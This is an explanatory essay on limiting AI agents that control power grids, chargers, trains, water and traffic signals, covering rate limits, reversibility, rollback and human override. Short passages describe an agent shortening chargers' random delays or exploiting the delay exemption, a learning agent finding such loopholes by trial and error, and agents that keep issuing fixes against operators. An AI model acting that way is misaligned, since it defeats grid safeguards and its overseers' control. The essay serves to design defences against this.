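Britain's grid runs at 50 Hz. Its operator, NESO, plans for a future largest loss of 1,800 MW, with frequency falling by no more than 0.5 Hz per second (*Frequency Risk and Control Report*, 2025). By the formula, that requires 90,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. NESO adds 12,000 for the inertia that would be lost with the unit, for a minimum of 102,000.

At that minimum, the 200,000 chargers would make the frequency fall by about 0.34 Hz per second, which is within the limit. But a large power source could fail in the same few seconds. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a consultant's blog post, puts the largest single source NESO must hold reserves against at 1,400 MW. Losing a source that size during the surge would double the shortfall, and the frequency would fall by about 0.75 Hz per second.

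NESO's policy covers the loss of any single unit but not every combination of simultaneous losses, because NESO considers full cover too expensive. The policy adds 200 MW of fast response beyond what single losses require. A cautious cap on the load one fleet may switch at once would be about 200 MW, or 29,000 chargers.

Caps on individual companies can miss a fault that several companies share. The UK government's *Large load controllers* describes a plan to apply cybersecurity rules to organizations that control at least 300 MW through smart appliances, about the load of 43,000 chargers. Five companies with 280 MW each would be below that threshold, but if they used the same scheduling software, one faulty update could switch all 1,400 MW.

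### Britain's random delay

The simplest way to spread out the starts is to have each charger wait a random time. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require this in Britain. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, set to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds.

If 200,000 chargers receive the same start command, about 20,000 will start in each of the next 10 minutes, so demand rises by about 140 MW per minute. Chance will typically change the count in a given minute by no more than about 130 chargers, or 1 MW. With the 1,800-second delay, the rise would be 47 MW per minute.

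The regulations themselves create a need for the delay, because they also require chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which they define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Many cars are plugged in by 10 p.m., and without a delay they could all start charging at that moment. The delay also applies when chargers reduce their power, which is sensible because 200,000 chargers stopping together would push the grid frequency up.

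A random delay needs no communication between chargers and postpones charging by an average of 5 minutes. But it limits only how fast demand rises, and the full 1,400 MW is on the grid after 10 minutes. If a wrong command caused the surge and operators took 6 minutes to stop it, 840 MW of charging would already have started.

Because the delay runs in the charger, a company's AI agent can't avoid it by sending commands faster, but it might find other ways around it. The regulations let the charger skip the delay if an equivalent one has already preceded the command, so a charger that relies on the company's software to confirm this has no protection of its own. They also require the maximum delay to be adjustable over a network. An agent with permission to adjust it could shorten the delay to almost nothing on every charger and then start them all.

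### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, which involved no AI, shows why speed limits are useful and how slow action can do harm. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the physics for non-specialists. Power lines consume reactive power when heavily loaded, which lowers the voltage, and produce it when lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that consume reactive power.

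Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant cut its output, the voltage rose because the plant absorbed less reactive power and the lines carrying its electricity were less heavily loaded.

To calm the oscillations before the blackout, operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, all of which raised the voltage. By 12:32 p.m. the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was still within Spain's limits.

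Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that plants without a ramp limit sometimes changed output so fast that the effect was comparable to a switching event, such as disconnecting a piece of equipment. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's findings, links fast ramps to changes in market schedules. If many plants follow the same schedule, they change output at the same moment.

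The disconnections began at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage and the grid lost 355 MW of wind and solar generation. At 12:33:16 it lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, and a second later 928 MW across several provinces, for a total of 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Each loss left the grid absorbing less reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage and helped trigger the next loss. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. By 12:33:24 the Iberian grid had separated from the rest of Europe and collapsed.

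A ramp limit would have slowed the first stage. The 500 MW reduction happened at a rate of more than 600 MW per minute. With a limit of 100 MW per minute, it would have taken five minutes. That alone might not have prevented the blackout, but it would have given operators more time to lower the voltage.

They needed that time because they had to switch Spain's shunt reactors manually. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, and they could not connect the rest before the voltage rose out of control. In France, according to Bialek, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

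The operators acted too quickly for periodic analysis tools to keep up, but still too slowly to control the voltage. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. In one 10-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed a voltage setpoint on a direct-current link. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in how people see the grid operator's performance, paid for EPRI's review, but EPRI bases its list of actions on ENTSO-E's earlier factual report.

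A single speed limit on every action would have been a mistake here, because it would have slowed both the changes in output that raised the voltage and the connection of reactors that could have lowered it. The panel recommends both smoothing rapid changes in power and connecting shunt reactors automatically. An AI agent's speed limits should likewise depend on the direction of the change and the state of the grid. When the voltage is high, an agent could have a strict limit on how fast it reduces a solar plant's output and a much looser one on how fast it connects reactors.

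### Data centers that left the grid together

Automatic devices can also act together without a schedule or central command. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Such faults often clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically reconnected it several times. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another drop in voltage. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports six drops in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

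About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. Their own controls, not utility equipment, had switched them to batteries and generators to protect the computers inside. Many data centers count voltage drops and typically move to backup power after three within a minute, staying there until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

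The grid's frequency and voltage rose. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to disconnect equipment to bring the voltage back to normal. Both automatic systems had worked as intended, but nobody had checked how they would interact. The line was supposed to try reconnecting after a fault, and the data centers were supposed to disconnect from an unreliable supply.

NERC's timings suggest that little coordination would have been needed to keep the demand on the grid. No minute of the sequence contained more than four drops, so a rule requiring five would not have triggered. Under the usual rule of three, delaying the line's third drop by about 45 seconds would have been enough, with the rest of its sequence unchanged. Even a mixture of settings would have kept some of the demand on the grid.

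A larger event followed two years later, on July 22, 2026. A line in Northern Virginia failed and protective equipment disconnected it normally, but about 3,800 MW of data-center demand also left the grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage enough to make about 1,100 MW more disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

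Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies copied successful designs from site to site, and the identical designs tripped together. Savalia wants companies to drop the counting rules and coordinate their settings with the utilities, which would have to publish how their lines reconnect. The argument is persuasive, though Savalia concedes that some existing equipment can't ride through these voltage drops.

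### Fleets of learning agents

It is harder to predict what agents will do together when they learn their own rules than when they follow a simple rule that engineers can read. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project is working on groups of learning agents for car chargers, heat pumps and batteries, because central control of millions of small devices would take too much computing and communication. According to the project, a lack of safety guarantees has so far kept grid operators and the companies that manage such devices from adopting this kind of AI.

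Even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes matters in a large fleet. Suppose each of $N$ devices has a typical error $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical error of the whole fleet is

$$\sigma_{\text{fleet}} = \sigma\sqrt{N\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}$$

If 10,000 batteries each have an error of 5 kW, the total error is 0.5 MW when the errors are uncorrelated, because they mostly cancel. With a correlation of only 0.01, the total is about 5 MW, and if all the errors are identical, it is 50 MW. Agents with the same training data or price forecast will almost certainly make positively correlated errors, so operators can learn little about the fleet's total error by testing one device.

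Agents can also overreact together when each is behaving sensibly by itself. Imagine ten agents, each in charge of a group of batteries, that all detect a surplus of 50 MW on the grid. A single agent could fix this by charging at 50 MW. If all ten do so, they draw 500 MW and turn the surplus into a shortage of 450. If they all respond to the shortage in the same way, the next surplus is 4,050 MW, or whatever the batteries can manage. In general, if each of $N$ agents corrects a fraction $k$ of the imbalance $e$ it sees, the next imbalance is

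$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - Nk)\,e$$

When $N$ agents each correct a fraction $k$ of an imbalance at the same time, the imbalance shrinks only if $Nk$ is between 0 and 2. Ten agents that each correct a tenth of it remove it in one step. If each corrects a quarter, they overshoot and leave an imbalance one and a half times as large in the opposite direction. The right share for each agent depends on how many others are responding, which an agent may not be able to know. Ramp limits and random delays help because they let each agent see part of the others' response before it finishes its own.

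A cap on each agent's power keeps the swings from growing without limit, but ten agents capped at 100 MW each can still cause a swing of 1,000 MW together. The fleet also needs a total cap, enforced by something outside the agents, such as software that grants each one a share of the allowed change. That software becomes a single point of failure. If it goes down, each agent should keep a small fixed share and not assume that the whole amount is available.

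A learning agent that is rewarded more for acting sooner may find any exemption its designers left open, such as a command that skips the random delay. It doesn't need to understand the purpose of the delay, since trial and error will favor whichever command works faster.

### When limits get in each other's way

Limits that are reasonable individually can cause trouble in combination. Suppose a faulty agent controls the battery with a budget of six changes per hour, and uses four of them to move 100 MW in the wrong direction. When it receives correct data, it has only two changes left to start back, so the battery remains 50 MW off for more than half an hour. A better budget would count only moves away from the operator's plan, or reserve some changes for the return.

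Random delays can also lead an agent to start too many chargers. Suppose it wants 700 MW of charging and starts 100,000 chargers. If it checks after five minutes, only about half of them are running because of the delay. The agent might conclude that the other half failed to respond and start 50,000 more. Once all the delays have passed, the total is 1,050 MW. To prevent this, the minimum time between the agent's commands has to be longer than the chargers' maximum delay. If someone raises that maximum from 600 to 1,800 seconds to make the grid safer, an agent that still waits only 600 seconds will start making this mistake.

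Limits can also keep an agent from responding fast enough to events outside its control. If demand falls by 20 MW per minute and the agent may reduce generation by only 10, the surplus grows by 10 MW every minute. The limit is still useful if other plants can make up the difference, but the engineer has to check that they can. If several operators each count on the same spare capacity, there will be too little when they all need it.

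### Limits in an emergency

Some actions have to be fast. The British charger rules suspend the random delay while a charger is providing "response services" to the grid, presumably because such help is of little use ten minutes late. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted seven seconds, which is extremely long for a transmission grid. According to EPRI, 35 devices that control reactive power switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the coordinated switching helped prevent a collapse. A strict minimum time between changes would have blocked most of that switching.

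The Swedish devices followed simple local controls that engineers had coordinated beforehand, which is very different from letting an agent lift its own limits whenever it detects an emergency. False data could lead the agent to detect an emergency that doesn't exist, and it would then lift the limits when they were most needed. The signal that relaxes a limit should therefore come from outside the agent, preferably from sensors that don't supply the agent's data.

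The emergency setting should also have limits. Engineers could let reactors connect one after another within seconds when the voltage is high, but have the sequence stop as soon as the voltage returns to normal. Otherwise the reactors could pull the voltage too low. EPRI warns that automatic schemes need careful design for this reason.

A well-established emergency action can be wrong for a particular emergency. As the Iberian grid collapsed, its frequency fell, and automatic systems disconnected customers to reduce demand, which is the standard response to a shortage of generation. But the underlying problem was high voltage. The disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking the disconnections would not have saved the grid. Still, a rule that relaxes an agent's limits because of low frequency should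 also check the voltage.

The ordinary limits matter again once the emergency is over. The data centers that left the grid in July 2024 reconnected without trouble, but NERC warns that ramp rates matter as much for large loads as for power plants. If 1,260 MW returned in the same minute, the grid would need that much more generation almost at once. At 50 MW per minute, the return would take about 25 minutes, which would barely disrupt the data centers as long as their generators have fuel.

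## Reversing commands and falling back to a safe state

A speed limit gives operators time to step in, but that time helps only if they can still undo the error. They can reclose a breaker or turn off a pump with a single command, but no command will make contaminated water drinkable, free a train that has locked itself out, or repair a transformer with burned insulation.

### A test for reversibility

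An action on a physical network should count as reversible only if somebody can detect the error and undo it before lasting harm begins. With $t_{\text{harm}}$ for the time between the action and the start of lasting harm, the test is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The fluoride pump in Sandy failed this test badly. Unplugging it took seconds, but for almost 44 hours nobody knew it was running. If an alarm had sounded within a minute, the pump might have passed despite the same mistake.

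The table applies the test to ten actions. The answers are rough judgments for ordinary conditions, and an operator would need times measured on the actual network.

| Network | Action | When lasting harm begins | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Give the main road 10 more seconds of green | After many cycles, when the side road's queue blocks another junction | Yes. Detectors show the queue, and the next cycle can restore the old timing |
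| Signals | Shorten the time pedestrians have to cross | In the first cycle, if cars start while someone is still in the road | No |
| Trains | Hold a train at a platform | After some minutes, when it delays the trains behind it | Yes. The dispatcher can see the train and release it |
| Trains | Cut the power between stations | Perhaps within an hour, when the cars grow hot and passengers try to climb out | Only if the trains can restart without a technician |
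| Power | Open one of two parallel lines | Within minutes or less, if the other line overloads | Only at light load |
| Power | Connect a generator that is out of step with the grid | In a fraction of a second, when the jolt strains the shaft | No |
| Gas | Raise the pressure in a network whose houses have no regulators | Within minutes, when appliance flames grow too large | No |
| Gas | Shut off a neighborhood's supply | When pilot lights go out | No. Technicians have to visit each house before the gas can safely return |
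| Water | Stop a pump for 10 minutes while the tank is full | After hours, when the tank runs low | Yes |
| Water | Overdose a treatment chemical | When the water reaches the first tap | Only while the plant still holds the water |

Several answers depend on the state of the network, so the agent's authority should too. The two gas entries show that the cautious-looking action is not always the reversible one. Closing a valve can leave hundreds of homes without heat until crews have visited every home, even though it seems safer than opening one.

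### Commands that expire and settings that persist

If an agent crashes or loses its connection just after sending a command, the equipment will keep following that command. The usual remedy is to make each command expire unless the agent renews it. Suppose an agent commands a battery to run 40 MW away from the operator's plan, and the command expires after 5 minutes unless renewed. The agent renews it every minute, so it can lose three renewals in a row without any effect. If the agent crashes, the command expires within 5 minutes, and the battery then takes another 4 minutes to return to the plan at its limit of 10 MW per minute. The command is therefore safe only if the grid can tolerate the battery's deviation from the plan for up to 9 minutes.

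Expiry protects against an agent that stops communicating, but not against a faulty agent that keeps renewing a bad command, unless each renewal has to pass through the gate again with fresh measurements. Expiry can also cause a sudden change across a large fleet. If a communications failure cuts off the agent controlling 200,000 car chargers, all their commands may lapse in the same second, so their return to normal needs a random delay, as the start does.

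When a command expires, the equipment can restore a stored setting. The last setting before the agent lost contact may be the mistake, so a safer rule is for the local controller to save a setting only after it has run for, say, a full day without an alarm. The controller should save it in memory that the agent can't write to. That memory also has to survive a restart, unlike the memory that held the speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines.

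A South African traffic-signal manual on SARTSMA's website calls for central systems to keep a command log from which they can restart after a computer fault or power failure. It also calls for each operator command to carry the name of the person who gave it. If an agent's commands are labeled too, staff can leave them out when they rebuild the system's settings.

### Two-stage commands and the order of steps

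Many grid control systems split a switching command into two messages. The first selects a breaker, and the equipment replies with the identity of the breaker it has selected. The second message operates the breaker, and the selection lapses if that message doesn't arrive soon. Unlike the small trial action in Xia's gate, selecting a breaker changes nothing on the network. This procedure catches a wrong address or a garbled message, but it doesn't catch an agent's wrong choice of breaker, because the agent will confirm the breaker it chose.

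Sending a command in two stages is more valuable when several devices have to change together. To retime ten neighboring junctions, an agent can send each one the new plan and wait for all ten to report that they have stored it and found it valid. It then sends them a common time to switch. If any junction doesn't report back, none of them switches, and the corridor keeps a plan that works. But if the message with the switch time reaches only seven junctions, the corridor runs on two plans at once, so the junctions also need a rule for detecting this and returning to the old plan.

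Longer jobs often include a step that nobody can take back, and it should come last. Suppose a job has four steps, each of which fails 5% of the time, and one is irreversible. If the irreversible step comes first, the chance that it succeeds and a later step then fails is

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.95^3) \approx 14\%$$

If a step fails after an irreversible one, the crew can be stuck partway through, unable to go back. Putting the irreversible step last means the crew takes it only after every other step has worked. In the Merrimack Valley, the hazardous step was cutting off the old gas main. If the plan had required the crew to move the regulators' sensing lines to the new main and confirm their readings first, the regulators would not have opened.

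A job with two irreversible steps can't put both of them last. The next best option is to start with the reversible steps most likely to fail, so that if the job fails, it is likely to fail early.

### The train lockouts of August 2019

Stopping is a popular fallback because a stopped machine rarely runs into anything. But a water network that stops pumping can lose pressure, which can let dirty groundwater seep in through leaks, and a stalled robotaxi can block a street. Stopping to protect equipment can also be very expensive for everyone else. When Britain's grid frequency dropped on August 9, 2019, an oil refinery shut itself down to protect its machinery and needed several weeks to resume full operations, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a government-commissioned review.

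The same drop in frequency stranded trains. At 4:52 p.m., lightning struck a transmission line, and at least 2,000 MW of generation disconnected. The grid operator had only about 1,000 MW of backup ready. The frequency fell from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, and an automatic scheme cut off more than a million customers to stop the fall. Those customers all had power again within 45 minutes.

The overhead lines above the affected trains mostly stayed live, but the trains' own software stopped them (Office of Rail and Road, *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019*, 2020). Siemens had programmed its Class 700 and Class 717 trains, which serve London and its suburbs, to disconnect their motors within 0.2 seconds if the supply fell below 49 Hz. This was a good fallback in the original design, because the motors would reconnect by themselves once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz. The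 gap between the two thresholds would keep them from switching on and off repeatedly near the limit.

The trains did not behave that way on August 9. Those with an older version of the software stayed locked out until the driver reset the battery supply, and on those with a newer version even a reset did not work. Siemens had a sensible reason for the change. Drivers could clear many kinds of lockout with a battery reset, often without knowing the cause. If a damaged component had caused the lockout, a reset could restore power to it and start a fire. Siemens therefore made certain lockouts permanent, including those triggered by low supply frequency, so that only a technician with a laptop could clear them after finding the cause.

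The low-frequency trigger should not have been on the list. The lockout keeps a train's electrical interference out of the signaling circuits, and that risk ends when the frequency recovers, as it did within five minutes, when it returned to 50 Hz. Siemens later accepted that a temporary dip should not have caused a permanent lockout.

Sources differ on how many trains were affected. The Office of Rail and Road reports that 29 trains were locked out, of which drivers recovered 7 and technicians 22, although its conclusion says that 30 needed a technician. The government review's interim report, excerpted in Resilience First (2019), says 60 trains shut down and drivers restarted about half. Bialek (2019) adds in lecture slides that those restarts took no more than 10 minutes, so the Office may have counted only the trains that stayed stuck. On either count, at least 22 trains had to wait for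 a technician.

The wait was long because there were more trains than technicians and some trains were hard to reach. The companies immediately sent 18 technicians and found more over the next hour. Informed Sources (2019), a rail trade column, reports that passengers were trapped for up to eight hours. The trains had switched to battery power, which left them with emergency lighting and only fans for ventilation, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*. The railway canceled 371 services and partly canceled another 220. The rail regulator says full service returned within 24 hours, but according to the government's review, major delays continued into Sunday, two days later.

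A fallback that needs a site visit is workable when one train breaks down. Most of the faults behind permanent lockouts are of that kind, and they seldom strike many trains together. Grid frequency is the same everywhere, so every train with the same software locked out at the same moment. If $N$ machines need a visit of length $t_{\text{visit}}$ and there are $k$ crews, recovery takes roughly

$$t_{\text{recover}} \approx \frac{N}{k}\, t_{\text{visit}}$$

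If a faulty update locks out 500 traffic signals and each visit takes half an hour, 10 crews need 25 hours to visit them all. In 2019, luck limited the damage because the new software had reached only part of the train fleet, so drivers could restart the other trains themselves.

The regulator recommended a software patch for the whole fleet, so that low frequency would no longer cause permanent lockouts, and a review of every other trigger on the list. Designers of a fallback for an AI agent could review each trigger in the same way. The equipment can return to service automatically, preferably at staggered times, if the cause is external and measurable and has ended. If the cause may be inside the equipment or the agent, someone should investigate first.

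### A traffic-signal computer that failed in Maryland

A central computer in Montgomery County, Maryland, coordinated about 750 traffic signals and switched them to rush-hour timing. It crashed just before midnight on November 3, 2009. Staff restarted it, but it crashed again by 3 a.m., and they did not finish reconnecting the signals until 11 p.m. on November 5.

The fallback kept the signals lit and alternating, and county officials told a council committee that the failure had not been a safety issue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009). But without the computer, the signals ran on their ordinary off-peak timing and were no longer coordinated with one another. This caused little disruption in the first few hours because it was the middle of the night. It then continued through four rush hours, with long delays on the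 main commuter roads.

The county also had to improvise much of its response. Crews retimed about 200 signals by hand, using reports from a traffic plane and bus drivers to decide where to go. The Washington Times (2009) reports that the county made its buses free. Staff telephoned a retired contractor to trace the fault and eventually fixed it by replacing a part. Nobody established why the part had failed. The county's chief of traffic engineering said the cause wasn't worth investigating in equipment more than 25 years old.

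Afterward, crews installed backup units at 200 junctions so that those signals could keep to their schedule without the computer, and planned another 200. The system failed again about seven months later, before they had finished, when an air conditioner leaked and the power to the computer room shut off automatically. Most signals still depended on the computer and went back to off-peak timing until about 9 a.m., as the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again* (2010) reports. By June 2012 the county had replaced the computer.

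The signals did much better in June 2026, when a fiber-optic fault cut the control center's live view of about 450 of them. They kept running on schedule, according to Montgomery County's *Montgomery Update* (2026), but the county had lost its means of detecting outages. With thunderstorms on the way, it asked residents to report dark signals by telephone. An agent in charge of those signals would have lost the same live view, and it should not have treated missing data from a junction as evidence that the signals there were working.

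A fallback plan for traffic signals should be a full weekly schedule, with a clock at each junction so the signals can follow it. If an AI agent retimes a city's signals every day for two years, the stored schedule may no longer suit the traffic. Traffic engineers would have to update it regularly and run the streets on it occasionally, at times they choose, to check whether it still works.

### Undo and rollback for AI agents

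Research on undoing the actions of AI agents has grown quickly in 2025 and 2026, mostly for software tasks. Much of it borrows from databases. The saga pattern, which dates from 1987, divides a long job into small steps, each with a compensating step that cancels its effect. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to LLM agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a stack of everything the agents have done, and a separate undo agent works back through it.

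Such a record is as useful in a control room as in a data center, but replaying it backward is riskier in a control room because each compensating step is a new command to a network that has since changed. Suppose an agent wrongly discharges a battery at 100 MW for an hour in the late afternoon. The literal inverse is to charge it at 100 MW for an hour, which would add 100 MW of demand to the evening peak. Compensating commands therefore need to pass the same gate and obey the same rate limits as any other command.

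*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Physical networks often fail all three. A few sensors don't record the whole state of a water system. The drivers in 2019 lacked either the authority or the laptop they needed to clear a permanent lockout. People may also drink the water before a change to it is reversed.

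The study sorts agents' tools into five classes, from R0 for those that only read to R4 for irreversible disclosures and anything the software doesn't recognize. Of 536 real tools, 203 did more than read, and 115 of those were in R4. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher, less reversible class. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery. If it is this hard to agree on labels for software tools, a utility should not let a vendor or an LLM label its valves and breakers without timing the recovery.

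Two of the study's rules apply directly to physical infrastructure. An unfamiliar action counts as irreversible until someone shows otherwise, and an action that depends on a backup has to wait until the software has confirmed the backup. In the study's tests on text files, restoring a whole file to its state before the agent's edit erased changes that someone else had made later. A control room could make the same mistake by restoring the morning's valve positions after a repair crew has closed one of the valves to dig up a pipe. One safer method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. Another merged the two sets of changes and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. Only the first is a sensible default for valves and breakers.

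The study's classes also assume that each tool works as requested. But a valve may stick halfway or a breaker may fail to close, so the command to undo an action may not work.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the beliefs by deleting part of the agent's context, but it can only partly restore the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so that the agent can try something else. This suits a software sandbox, where a checkpoint captures the files and running programs, but no one can take a checkpoint of a gas network. If software rolls back only the agent's context, the agent may act as if a valve it closed ten minutes ago were still open.

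*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that an agent's notes can become stale when software restores its environment to an earlier state. After any reversal or fallback on a physical network, the agent should discard its beliefs about the equipment and read the sensors again, though it can keep what it learned about why its plan failed.

Rollback is still rare even in software. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Most of these systems do not record which information led to each action. An operator who learns that a sensor has been wrong since Tuesday needs such a record to list the commands that relied on its readings.

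Lorin Hochstein, who writes about reliability in software systems, expects that agents will sometimes make an incident worse by trying to repair it, and that people will join in only after several failed attempts. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) even imagines operators fighting agents that keep issuing new fixes. This is a prediction, not a finding, but guarding against it takes little effort on a physical network. A trigger outside the agent can start the fallback to a safe state, and entering that state can suspend the agent's credentials so that its next repair attempt never reaches the equipment.

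## Human approval and override

When an automatic fallback goes wrong, as it did on the British trains in 2019, people have to clear up the result. An override should let them step in sooner. With approval before action, the agent's proposal takes effect only after a person accepts it. With supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a takeover, the person runs the equipment instead of the agent.

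A company can truthfully describe any of these as human control, but they make different demands on the person.

| The person needs | Approval before action | Supervision with power to stop | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The network can wait for the action | A wrong action does little harm before the person stops it | There is time to understand the situation and make a plan |
| A true picture | The likely effect of one action, from data the agent did not supply | Whether the equipment is behaving normally | The state of the whole network, including jobs the agent has half finished |
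| Authority | To refuse without having to prove the agent wrong | To stop first and investigate later | To run the network and direct crews |
| A working control | Equipment that ignores unapproved commands | A stop that bypasses the agent's own software | Manual controls that work while the agent is down |
| Practice | Enough wrong proposals to know what one looks like | Drills | Regular hours of running the network by hand |

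Human override can fail because the operator lacks a single control or piece of information. The gas controller in Ohio saw the pressure alarm from the Merrimack Valley but had no remote valve to close. The on-call operator in Sandy looked at the well's data within a day of the first complaints, but the display did not show the fluoride pump.

Takeover is the hardest of these jobs because the person has to make decisions continually to run the network, rather than just once to refuse a proposal. They are also likely to have to take over at a bad time, because agents tend to fail when conditions are unusual.

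### The time condition

An override works only if people can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before lasting harm begins. The test for reversibility is the same, except that it concerns undoing an action rather than blocking or stopping it. Under supervision, the time available is measured from when the agent acts. When an action needs approval first, the time limit depends on the problem the action is meant to solve, since leaving a proposal unanswered for too long has the same effect as rejecting it.

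Grid operators already work with such deadlines. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by academics and staff of European grid, railway and air traffic operators, describes a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes, and a power plant needs 8 minutes to change its output enough to prevent this. The operator then has 7 minutes to decide. If the operator needs 4 minutes to check a proposal, approval is feasible when an AI agent prepares it in 1 minute, but not when the agent spends 5 minutes looking for a cheaper solution.

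The times in the following table are rough, and an operator would have to measure them on the actual network.

| Action | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a line with a short circuit | A fraction of a second | Nothing. A relay has to act alone |
| Connect reactors while the voltage is running away | Seconds | Very little, as Spain's manually switched reactors showed. People can approve an automatic scheme beforehand |
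| Adjust the green times at one junction | One signal cycle | Approve the limits, but not each adjustment |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Several minutes | Approve, if the proposal comes early and with its simulation |
| Reorder trains after a breakdown | Minutes | Approve a proposal or work out another |
| Split an air traffic sector before a busy period | Often an hour or more | Approve, or plan the split by hand |
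| Lift a cap on solar exports | Hours | Approve, after reading independent meters |

A law can require human oversight of an action near the top of the table, but it can't supply the missing minutes.

### The capacity condition

Even when each decision is slow enough for a person, there may be too many of them. If $N$ machines each send $\lambda$ requests an hour and a person needs $s$ hours to answer one, the number of people kept fully busy is

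$$k = N \lambda s$$

If 500 vehicles each make 6 requests an hour and a person takes 30 seconds to answer each one, the 3,000 hourly requests require 25 hours of work, which keeps 25 people fully busy. A company would need somewhat more than 25 people because requests arrive in bunches and people take breaks.

If something makes every vehicle send ten times as many requests, the company needs 250 assistants. If it has only 30, they can answer 60 requests a minute, so each of the 500 vehicles gets an answer about every 8 minutes instead of every minute, and spends more than 7 of those minutes in the queue. The fleet almost stops even though the assistants are working as fast as before.

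Staffing for average demand works when vehicles run into trouble independently, because they usually need help at different times, but it fails when a shared cause leaves many of them needing help at the same time.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

That Saturday, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

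Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant, a person who advises the car's software but doesn't drive, for confirmation and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a spike in requests that day created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

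In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots. It resumed most service the next day.

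Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some accounts misreport the total as 1,500 stalled cars, more than Waymo had there. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the backlog, but nobody outside the company can say by how much without the length and location of each stop.

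SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) count 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes, and a third blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

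City dispatchers had their own override, a Waymo hotline for getting cars moved. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Like the confirmation requests, the hotline depended on someone at Waymo being free. It had also failed earlier, on June 8, 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

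According to the city's records, a Waymo car was blocking traffic at the burning substation when the first fire crew arrived at 2:20 p.m., and firefighters had to spend time moving it. A backlog that began at 5 p.m. may therefore not explain every stop that day.

### Why the cars waited so long

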